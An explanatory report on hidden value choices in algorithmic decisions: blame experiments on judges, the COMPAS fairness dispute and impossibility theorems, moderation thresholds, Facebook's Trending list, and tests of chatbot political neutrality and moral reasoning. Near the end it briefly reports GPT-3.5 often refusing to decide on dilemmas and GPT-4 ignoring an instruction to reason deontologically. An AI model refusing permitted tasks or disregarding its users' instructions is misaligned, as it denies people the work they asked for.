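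The first study combined two American samples, of 923 and 1,842 people, who rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10. Compared with a judge who decided alone:

- A judge who followed the algorithm received more blame, by 9% of the scale, or about 0.8 points.
- A judge who rejected the algorithm's advice also received more, by about 6%, or half a point.

Advice from a probation officer had similar effects to advice from the algorithm, with no reliable difference between them. Participants put some blame on an algorithm that had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less.

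The increases were small and did not recur reliably in a second study with 1,423 people, so they are not enough to conclude that using an algorithm brings a judge more public blame. But there was no sign in either study that following one protects her from it.

The second study suggests a reason. Some participants thought a judge who followed the algorithm had failed to use her own judgment, and they blamed her more for it. Ozer and colleagues caution that this explanation is not very robust. Participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more for rejecting the algorithm's advice than those who trusted experts least. Voters may therefore disagree about whether a judge who overrules an algorithm is being reckless or sensible.

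The findings contradict the claim that the public will excuse an official who followed a machine, at least after a visible tragedy, but they don't show that officials know this. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where an algorithm recommending leniency made judges about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. She suggests that judges expect part of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation. If so, they may be relying on protection that the public wouldn't give them.

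An official may also use an algorithm to reassure herself. *AI as moral cover* (2025) argues that people tend to follow algorithmic advice that confirms a stereotype and dismiss advice that contradicts it, while still believing they are objective. A loan officer could reject women when the model agreed with him, overrule it when it didn't, and think he was following the data. The argument is theoretical, and the blame experiments can't test it because they measured the public's view of the judge rather than her view of herself.

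They also tested only one kind of mistake and left out wrongful jailing, which usually stays hidden because nobody sees what the defendant would have done if free. The public may blame a judge less for that mistake, and an algorithm might do more to shield her from blame. The scenario did not involve discrimination either, so it can't show whether a judge could blame the machine if her decisions were harsher on Black defendants. In every version, a human made the final decision. When a benefits agency cuts off payments automatically, people may find it harder to name anyone responsible.

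### Reading a fairness rating

Suppose a city asks 100 residents to rate, from 1 to 7, how fair bail decisions would be from a human judge and from an AI. The ratings below are invented.

| Respondents | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80 who expect an even-handed judge | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 20 who expect a biased judge | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| All 100 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

If the city reported only that residents consider the human fairer, the report would be true but misleading, because the 20 people who expect bias rate the AI 1.3 points higher than the human. These 20 rate the AI exactly as everyone else does and differ only in what they expect from the judge, so it would be just as misleading to say they have special faith in machines. If the city appointed judges they trusted, their preference for AI could disappear.

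A fairness rating can therefore depend on who gave it and which human they had in mind. The judge in the experiments by Chen and colleagues was experienced and accurate, and participants read nothing suggesting prejudice. The half-point advantage they gave the human might shrink or reverse among people who had seen a judge treat their neighbours badly, as it did for decisions about kidneys and kindergarten places once people thought about human bias.

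Mok and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, even if it was plainly biased against some group. John Smith was always refused bail, so his case can't show how people rate an AI judge that grants it. The participants lost nothing themselves, and a defendant who has just been refused bail might rate the procedure much lower than they did, whether the judge was an AI or a human. To learn which judge losing defendants find fairer, researchers would have to ask people with something at stake, and compare those who lost before an AI with those who lost before a human.

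## Finding the value choices in risk scores and rankings

Most participants in the court experiments judged a machine from a single case or a short description. More evidence does not always settle whether a machine is fair. In 2016, a team of journalists and a software company analysed the same thousands of cases with known outcomes, largely agreed on the figures, and reached opposite conclusions about racial bias.

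COMPAS is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they entered jail, and the software turned their answers into a score from 1 to 10. The company, Northpointe, labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

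### ProPublica's charge and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* called the COMPAS software biased against Black people. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores through a public records request and searched court and jail records to see whom the police had arrested again within two years. They counted any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

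| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms: share of non-reoffenders who had scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Misses: share of reoffenders who had scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those scoring medium or high who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge on the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged as risky, while white reoffenders were more often rated low risk. Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on the third row, arguing that a medium or high score meant nearly the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica replied that about 60% of flagged defendants in both groups did reoffend, but that the errors still affected the two groups unequally.

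The two sides were answering different people's questions. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the score is to flag him as dangerous, while a judge wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend.

### The same score for two groups

Simple arithmetic usually prevents even a better score from satisfying both the defendant and the judge. In an invented example, 500 of the 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 in another. In both groups, the score flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. It therefore wrongly flags 40% of the people who don't reoffend in the first group, but 10% in the second.

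| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| False alarms | 200 | 80 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-alarm rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 80 / 800 = 10% |

Among people who never reoffend, those in the first group are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the second. Nobody treated the groups differently on purpose, and the score is equally good at finding reoffenders in both. But the first group has more reoffenders, so the score flags more people in it, and the resulting false alarms are spread over fewer people who never reoffend.

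Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general formula:

false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the base rate (the share of the group that reoffends), and PPV is the positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who reoffend). The formula gives a false-alarm rate of (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.6 = 0.4 for the first group and (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.6 = 0.1 for the second. If two groups have the same PPV and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false-alarm rates have to differ.

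Suppose the designers insist on a 10% false-alarm rate for the first group too. They then have to give up equality somewhere else:

| | Reoffenders caught | Flagged people who reoffend | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second group | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| First group, original score | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| First group, if the score still catches 60% | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| First group, if a flag still means 60% | 15% | 60% | 10% |

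In the third row, the score flags 300 reoffenders and only 50 other people. Flagged people in the first group are now much more likely to reoffend than flagged people outside it, which gives a judge a reason to treat flagged people differently according to their group. In the last row, flagged people are equally likely to reoffend whatever their group, but the score fails to flag 425 of the first group's 500 reoffenders.

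Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Among people with a stated risk of 30%, for example, 30% reoffend in each group.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

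No method of assigning scores can meet all three fairness criteria, except in two special cases. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends such results from particular combinations of criteria to any finite checklist.

In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal predictive value was bound to produce unequal errors of some kind. This answers part of ProPublica's charge, but COMPAS could still be biased in other ways. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) found that Black defendants' risk scores were 12 to 19% higher than those of other people with similar criminal histories, incomes and locations. Unequal reoffending rates alone would not explain a gap between otherwise similar people, although the estimate depends on which characteristics the researchers hold constant.

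### When the conflict disappears

One of the two special cases is perfect prediction. If the score flagged exactly the 500 people in the first group and the 200 in the second who go on to reoffend, it would make no errors in either group. The other is equal base rates. If 200 people reoffended in each group, the score in the example would produce 80 false alarms among 800 people in both. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the situation is close to one of these cases.

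Base rates can change, however, if people respond to the penalties attached to a score. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, use this response to remove the statistical conflict. The designer first equalises the error rates, partly by randomising some decisions, and then adjusts the penalties until both groups offend equally often. But the penalties may then be unequal, so that a flagged person might face six months in jail in one group and three months in the other. Penn and Patty note that societies already accept some unequal penalties, such as fines that rise with income, and that equal penalties are sometimes enough.

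When the conflict remains, the purpose of the score can help people decide which inequality matters most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal miss rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, and equal false-alarm rates for detention, where each false alarm can jail someone who would not have offended. Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise error rates, but two people with the same score may then be treated differently.

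### What to predict and which data to use

Risk scores involve other value choices besides fairness between groups, such as how to measure reoffending. ProPublica counted new arrests, as Northpointe's guidance suggested, but an arrest depends on the police as well as the offender. Suppose that 600 people in each of the invented groups commit another crime, and the police arrest 500 of them in the first group and 200 in the second. The true reoffending rates are equal, but half of the 800 people counted as "non-reoffenders" in the second group did reoffend but were not arrested. A score that predicted these arrests perfectly would rate the first group as more dangerous.

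Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, give another example of how much the choice of outcome to predict matters. A police department that wants software to find good recruits must first define a good officer. It will hire different people if it measures officers by their number of arrests than if it measures them by their rapport with residents. Voters who disagree about policing will disagree about this choice too, however accurate the predictions are.

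The designers also choose what information to collect. An employer might look up rankings of four-year colleges, which white students attend at higher rates, but ignore two-year colleges, which Black students attend at higher rates. Leaving race out of the data doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because a neighbourhood or a school can stand in for it. Including race can sometimes help. If teachers write weaker references for Black pupils than they deserve, those pupils will later do better at college than their references suggested. An algorithm needs data on race to detect this and correct for it. People disagree about whether colleges should use race in this way.

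### Where to set the threshold

A score becomes a decision only when somebody chooses a threshold. ProPublica's critics argued that it should have counted only scores above a higher cut-off, such as 7, as predictions of reoffending. Chouldechova found that the errors were still substantially unequal at that cut-off. She also noted that a cut-off that high is hard to reconcile with estimates that releasing a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

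These estimates imply different thresholds. If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, flagging someone is worthwhile when the chance of reoffending exceeds 1 / (1 + r). With r = 2.6, the threshold is 1 / 3.6, or 28%. With r = 15, it is 1 / 16, or about 6%. A defendant with a 20% chance of reoffending therefore goes free under the first estimate but not under the second, even if everyone accepts the 20%. Part of the harm can be measured, such as the damage done by burglaries, but how much a month of an innocent person's liberty is worth depends on values.

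The same problem arises when software decides what people may post online. Suppose a social network's filter gives every post a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to break the rule against hate speech. Out of 10,000 posts about immigration, 1,000 break the rule. The network is considering two thresholds:

| Remove posts that score above | Hateful posts left up | Permitted posts removed |
|---|---|---|
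| 90 | 600 | 50 |
| 60 | 200 | 600 |

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the network should choose 90, which produces 650 errors, over 60, which produces 800. If leaving up a hateful post is twice as bad as removing a permitted one, the weighted totals become 1,250 for 90 and 1,000 for 60, so it should choose 60. More accurate software would reduce both kinds of error, but unless it eliminated them, somebody would still have to decide how bad each kind is compared with the other.

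The choice of threshold can also favour one side politically. Harsh but permitted criticism of immigration probably shares more words with hate speech than praise of immigration does, so most of the 600 wrongly removed posts might come from people who want less immigration. They could reasonably complain of bias, even though the network applied the same threshold to everyone. If the network set the threshold at 90 instead, immigrants could complain that it had left another 400 hateful posts online to spare 550 permitted ones.

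### Facebook's Trending list

Facebook added Trending, a list of popular topics, in 2014. In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported that workers had often left conservative stories out of the list, according to Reuters' *Facebook ‘Trending’ Topics Bias Report Sparks Social Media Fury* (2016). John Thune, the Republican chair of the Senate's commerce committee, demanded an explanation. In a letter quoted in Schumacher's *Facebook denies anti-conservative bias* (2016), he argued that Facebook was misleading the public if it presented the list as the work of "a neutral, objective algorithm" while people filtered it politically.

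Facebook investigated and found no systematic bias, though it could not rule out isolated cases. Stretch (2016) wrote in *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics* that reviewers had approved conservative and liberal topics at "virtually identical rates". Equal approval rates are one more measure of fairness, but they don't account for topics that never reached a reviewer. Facebook had also used lists of news outlets to find topics and judge their importance. Lists with few conservative outlets would have biased the selection even if the reviewers were fair. Facebook said it would stop using the lists.

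In August 2016 Facebook went further and had an algorithm select the topics, with employees only checking them. In *Search FYI*, Facebook gave scale as the main reason, since writing summaries by hand limited how many topics and countries Trending could cover. It also said it was automating sooner because of the feedback earlier that year, and that its team would now make "fewer individual decisions about topics". In the Reuters article *Facebook changes 'Trending' feature to rely less on human editors*, Abutaleb (2016) described the change as Facebook's latest attempt to stress its neutrality. Facebook said it had always hoped to automate Trending, so the wish to look neutral explains the timing better than it explains the decision to automate.

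Within days, Facebook's new, more automated Trending list featured a false report that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook apologised and said that its editors had mistaken the story for a real one, according to Associated Press' *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* (2016). The error therefore involved both the software and the remaining human editors. The Washington Post then recorded the trending stories every hour, and its results suggested that the list was still letting in fake stories, Fortune (2016) reported.

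Automation had not removed the editorial choices either. Another Fortune article from 2016 pointed out that choosing some items as newsworthy excludes others, whether a person or a program does it. Facebook's August system looked for topics with many mentions and a sharp recent rise in mentions. In January 2017, the company began to count how many publishers were covering a topic, as Cathcart (2017) explained in *Continuing Our Updates to Trending*. A story that thousands of people discussed but few publishers covered would now be less likely to trend. This helps keep out hoaxes, but a reader who thinks the press ignores conservative stories could see it as continuing the old bias. Facebook also stopped tailoring the list to each user, so that people would not miss important topics outside their interests.

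Facebook announced the end of Trending in June 2018. Hardiman (2018) said in *Removing Trending From Facebook* that people found the feature less and less useful and that it accounted for under 1.5% of clicks to news publishers. The company did not mention bias as a reason.

### Human judges make these choices too

None of this shows that people would decide more fairly without a score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem also applies to human decision-makers. A judge who jails the defendants she considers dangerous has a false-alarm rate for each group and a level of risk above which she will not release anyone, but she rarely writes these down and may not know what they are.

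Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. If a lawyer asks a hiring manager whether he would have hired the applicant had she been a man, he may lie or not know. With access to a hiring algorithm, the lawyer can change the applicant's sex in the data, run the program again and compare the results. She can also ask which outcome the designers told it to predict and which past employees they used as examples, and she doesn't need to read the code for any of this.

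These tests depend on safeguards that the law would have to provide. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues want designers to store the training data and other components of the algorithm and make them available for examination. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Because the county kept a COMPAS score for every defendant, reporters could calculate error rates, which nobody could have done for a judge's private impressions. But the formula was proprietary, so outsiders could not fully check how the software arrived at any one score.

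A well-designed score might also do better than judges by several measures at once. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues describe research on pretrial release in New York in which an algorithm distinguished high-risk from low-risk defendants better than judges did. With it, the city could in principle have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in crime, and Black and Hispanic defendants would have gained most. The city would still have to choose between jailing fewer people and jailing as many as before but preventing more crime.

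An audit can't determine the right threshold, but revealing the current one lets people argue about it openly. If a county publishes a rule to detain anyone with more than a 6% chance of reoffending, voters who think 28% would be fairer can campaign to change it. They might not, though, because people in the earlier experiments were often less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible.

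## Finding the value choices in a chatbot's political neutrality

A county that uses a risk score can publish the threshold above which it detains people, but a chatbot that discusses politics has no such number. When Anna asks one whether her state should tax carbon emissions, its makers' choices affect which arguments it mentions, how much space each gets and whether it recommends anything, but she can't look these choices up. AI companies nevertheless publish scores for political neutrality, and the US government has ordered its agencies to buy neutral models. The scores often disagree, partly because their designers mean different things by "neutral".

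### Where a chatbot's politics come from

A large language model first learns to predict text, most of it from the internet, and picks up opinions along with grammar and facts. Engel (2026) notes in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the leading models have probably learned from similar text, but that companies then train them in very different ways. People rate sample answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. Companies usually keep this feedback secret.

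The feedback can shift a model's politics. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on it disproportionately shared the opinions of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes (as cited in Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, 2026). Telling a model to answer as a member of another group did little to correct this.

Companies also give their chatbots written instructions at the start of every conversation. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic instructs Claude to use neutral terms and not to volunteer political opinions. Claude should also pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a political view so well that people who hold it would accept the description.

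Such instructions can strongly affect a model's political answers. Bućan and colleagues gave seven models 70 political statements to agree or disagree with, either with no special instructions or while playing one of 12 characters, such as a revolutionary leftist or a hardline social authoritarian. The instructions accounted for 88% of the variation in answers on economic questions and 93% on social questions, while differences between the models accounted for under 3%. The instructions mattered so much partly because the researchers designed the characters to span the political spectrum, including both moderate and extreme positions. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) kept the character fixed and varied the wording of the questions, and the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation. Neither result shows which influence matters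 more in ordinary use, because each depends on what the researchers varied.

Finally, when a chatbot searches the web, its answers depend on what it finds. The two partisan fact-checkers that He and colleagues built drew on different news sites. In tests that Anthropic describes in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), two Claude models searched the web when answering 92% and 95% of questions about the US midterm elections. Even a model with balanced training could give a slanted account of a candidate if most of the pages it found came from one side.

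### Five definitions and one carbon tax

Suppose Anna asks, "How much should companies in our state pay for each ton of carbon they emit?" In an invented poll, 40% of voters want no tax, 15% want $20 a ton and 45% want $50. Most economists in an equally invented survey want $60. A chatbot could try to be neutral in at least five ways:

| Idea of neutrality | Answer to Anna |
|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | No figure and no arguments |
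| Give both sides equal space | A paragraph for the tax and one against it, with no recommendation |
| Follow expert consensus | $60 |
| Take the midpoint of the electorate | $20, the figure wanted by the voter in the middle |
| Win approval from both sides | Whichever answer supporters and opponents both rate highly, which nobody can know without asking them |

Each approach involves a value choice. If the state has no carbon tax, a refusal leaves the tax's opponents with what they want. Following the economists gives great weight to what economists study, such as the cost of cutting emissions, and perhaps too little to a coal miner's attachment to his town. The midpoint depends on whose opinions count, since Anna's state may be greener than the country. It also depends on the type of average, because the mean of the voters' preferred taxes is $25.50, not $20.

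Giving each side equal space requires someone to decide which positions count as sides. One proposal is to include any like-minded group above a certain size. With room for four positions, for example, every group with at least a quarter of the voters would be guaranteed a place. In Anna's state, the opponents and the $50 group would qualify, but the voters who want $20 might not. A chatbot's balanced summary could therefore leave out $20, the neutral answer by the midpoint definition.

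Giving each side equal space also works poorly for factual questions. If Anna asked whether the climate is warming, a paragraph on each side would suggest that the evidence is evenly split. Following expert consensus works better for that question, but it can't settle how much today's drivers should pay to protect people born in 2080.

### Scoring answers by the approval of both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, developed the fifth definition and tested it on a large scale. They argue that neutrality exists to keep the trust of people who disagree, so those people should judge whether an answer is neutral.

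Their method first discards any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The method then picks the one among them with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| Answer on the carbon tax | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
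| Refusal | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Argues for the tax | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Follows the economists | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

The refusal has no gap, but the first step eliminates it because both sides prefer the two paragraphs. Of the remaining answers, the two paragraphs have the smallest gap, so they count as the most neutral.

For the main test, the researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans over values, including abortion, gun control, a carbon tax and a $15 federal minimum wage. They took ten questions on each issue from Reddit posts. The questions ranged from neutral to strongly for or against a policy. Each of the 200 questions received eight answers, for a total of 1,600. Five were ordinary answers, one each from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT also wrote the other three, which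 were one answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence about trade-offs.

The 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated each answer on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval and how often each kind of answer was the most neutral of the eight on an issue.

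| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% of issues |
| Gemini | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

By this measure, the ordinary answers of every model except Grok leaned liberal. Grok's were balanced on average, but mainly because liberals liked them less than the other models' answers. Conservatives gave Grok the same 0.60 as GPT. On 95% of the issues, there was another answer that one side liked more than Grok's and the other side liked at least as much as Grok's. Grok's answers also leaned in opposite directions depending on the issue. Liberals liked them more than conservatives did on abortion and a universal basic income, and less on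 deportation and taxing the wealthy.

People on each side approved of the balanced answer only about 8% less than of an answer that argued their own case. The gap was larger for conservatives on abortion (26%) and for liberals on moving money from the police to social services (14%). Some people objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

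All the answers, especially the models' ordinary ones, did worse on politically charged prompts. A chatbot that looks neutral when tested on carefully worded questions may therefore please people less on Reddit, where someone might ask why the government lets children die for gun owners.

The averages rest on thousands of ratings, but only about 190 people rated each kind of answer on each issue, so the winner on a single issue is less certain. All the balanced answers came from GPT, and none from Claude or Grok. Participants knew that an AI had written everything they read, so the study can't show whether their approval would have been higher or lower if the same text had come from a journalist.

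Stray and colleagues discuss two deeper objections. The first is that a flattering falsehood could please both sides. Stray and colleagues expect people to punish misleading arguments from their opponents, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they have not tested this. The second is that equal approval may be unfair when one side has far more power. The researchers reply that equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. That reply works better for a religious minority than for a small group of rich companies that oppose a carbon tax.

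### Asking users which way an answer leans

A year earlier, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had asked the simpler question of which party an answer seems to favour. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that over 10,000 Americans in their study judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, with about four times the perceived slant of Google's models, which people could not reliably distinguish from neutral.

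Both Republicans and Democrats saw a slant, though Democrats saw a smaller one. If only Republicans had seen it, the hostile media effect could have explained it, but Democrats had less reason to imagine that a chatbot was on their side.

The results for Grok differ between the two studies. Its maker, xAI, ranked second for perceived left-wing slant in the earlier study, but Grok was the only model without a liberal lean in the later one. xAI had released new models in between, so Grok may have changed. The studies also used different measures, and a conservative can notice that an answer leans left and still approve of it, perhaps because it is clear or treats his view politely.

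Westwood and his colleagues also told the models to take a neutral stance, and users found those answers less slanted and trusted them more. One of Google's models, for example, gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty and said that Americans had reached no consensus. Hall warns that this style can favour the status quo and that it doesn't suit every question. If a chatbot applied it to the shape of the Earth, users might see less slant and learn something false.

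### How Anthropic and OpenAI test their models

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about partisan bias reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by more than a quarter, so companies have a commercial reason to seem neutral. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests of political bias, but the tests check for different faults.

Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests from opposite political sides. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking Claude to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and then that the law weakens it. Claude loses marks if it answers one request with three full paragraphs and the other with a few bullet points. The test covers 150 topics, and it compares arguments by the quality of their evidence and how persuasive the writing is, according to Anthropic's published criteria. Separate measures cover how often a model acknowledges opposing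 views and how often it refuses.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. In April 2026, it reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These pairs show how well a model serves people who have already taken a side. They are a weaker guide to what Anna would read if she just asked whether a carbon tax was a good idea. The method also assumes that both requests deserve equally good arguments. If the evidence favours one side, a model can get a full score only by finding equally impressive evidence for the other or by leaving out some of the better evidence.

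OpenAI's test includes neutral questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, one version asks what role the border plays in security and the economy, and another begins, "Our country is being invaded". A second language model looks for five faults in each answer:

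- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying it with charged language
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side more fully when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models scored up to 0.138, and GPT-5 did about 30% better than its predecessors. Charged prompts produced more bias than neutral ones, as one would expect from the balanced approval study, and charged liberal prompts produced the most.

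OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, including those about recipes and computer code. If one answer in 100 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

OpenAI left web searches out of the test, although the choice of sources can slant an answer. It also refined the grader with reference answers that it wrote based on its own rules for ChatGPT. The test therefore measures how closely ChatGPT follows OpenAI's idea of objectivity, which a conservative or a socialist might not share. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

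Using an AI as the grader adds another source of error. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) applied a method like Anthropic's to 11 models. When three AI graders assessed the same pairs of texts, the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. That range is wider than the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini in Anthropic's comparison, so a different grader might change the ranking. However, all three graders found problems on the same topics. In the main analysis, 60 to 75% of pairs on gender, immigration and climate change were even-handed, compared with 85.5% overall.

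Graders can also have a political slant. Sakhawat and colleagues found that language models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. A company that trained its chatbot to satisfy such a grader could push balanced answers to the right. Asking liberals and conservatives to rate the answers would avoid this problem, but Stray and colleagues point out that the companies' tests do not include human ratings.

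### The US government's definition

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order defines a neutral model as a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

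This definition concerns the developer's intentions more than the reader's impression. A model that leaned left only because of its training text might satisfy the ban on deliberate bias, even if people in both parties could see the lean. The order's choice of diversity, equity and inclusion as its example is also political. The balanced approval study includes efforts to increase it at work among its 20 issues because Americans disagree about them. The order would look more neutral if it also named a dogma popular with conservatives.

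In December 2025 Reuters reported that the government would require companies to measure political bias in the models they sell to it. The choice of measure could decide which companies pass. Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's test, but users had perceived xAI's models from a few months earlier as more left-wing than almost any others. Both results could be correct, and a company would naturally submit the more favorable one.

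In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall criticised the order for giving no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias, or on how to avoid sliding into government censorship. He argues that without better tools, technology executives will in effect decide the politics of these models. But if officials imposed one strict measure, they would gain some of that power. Although the rules cover only what the government buys, Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed* suggests that companies may make the same changes to the chatbots they offer everyone.

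### Moral dilemmas

A model can favour no party and still have moral leanings that affect its advice on policy. Engel reports a test of four models, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral, on three dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five:

- A bystander can pull a lever to send a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five.
- Someone on a footbridge can stop the trolley by pushing a heavy man in front of it.
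- A doctor can save five patients at the expense of one who would otherwise survive.

All four models were more willing than people to pull the lever. In the other two dilemmas, Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice anyone, while the other three models were quite willing. If a health ministry asked a chatbot how to share out scarce treatments, its choice of chatbot could therefore affect who lived. A test for partisan bias would probably miss this difference, because neither party takes a position on dilemmas like these.

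Engel and his colleagues then told the models to judge by total harm, as a utilitarian would, or to follow deontological ethics, which holds that some acts are wrong even if they save more lives. A third instruction was to balance the two. Gemini adapted well to the instructions and Mistral to some extent, while Llama hardly changed. It was difficult to get Claude to accept utilitarian grounds for a decision.

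*Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) found similar differences among older OpenAI models tested on 41 dilemmas. GPT-4 was strongly utilitarian and essentially ignored the instruction to reason deontologically. GPT-3.5 was easier to influence but often refused to decide. The newer o3-mini followed the deontological instruction but would not balance the two approaches.

These results seem to conflict with Bućan and colleagues' finding that models changed their political answers easily. But the tasks were very different. Agreeing with a statement while playing a character has few consequences, whereas companies may have trained their models to be careful about killing people. A legislature that wants a model to apply its own values would have to test whether it does so on the subject at hand.

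Copying the public's moral views would not solve the problem either. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgments with people's on 1,618 real-life dilemmas. The models matched people where most people agreed, but did much worse where opinion was divided. A chatbot is therefore likely to be a poor guide to public opinion on contested questions.

### The case that full neutrality is impossible

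Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI can be completely neutral, for four main reasons:

- Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, which some political movements reject.
- The spectrum has no empty middle, because a moderate view is also a political position.
- Staying silent tends to help whoever is already stronger.
- Nobody could confirm that an answer was neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden.

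They also give a technical reason. Models are trained on biased text and feedback, and their output is partly random, so even a model that is balanced on average will sometimes produce a slanted answer.

The argument is persuasive against a chatbot that claims to have no values, but weaker against one that claims to be neutral by a stated measure. The balanced answers in the study by Stray and colleagues came within 0.01 of equal approval, and that result holds even though equality is itself a value. Fisher and colleagues concede that certain forms of neutrality may be possible for people who already accept values such as tolerance, and they recommend approximating neutrality instead of giving up on it.

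They describe eight approximations of political neutrality. Four apply to a single answer: the chatbot can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or label a biased answer as biased. Three apply to a whole system, which can treat all users alike, reflect each user's politics, or openly describe its biases. The last relies on people being able to choose among many chatbots with different politics.

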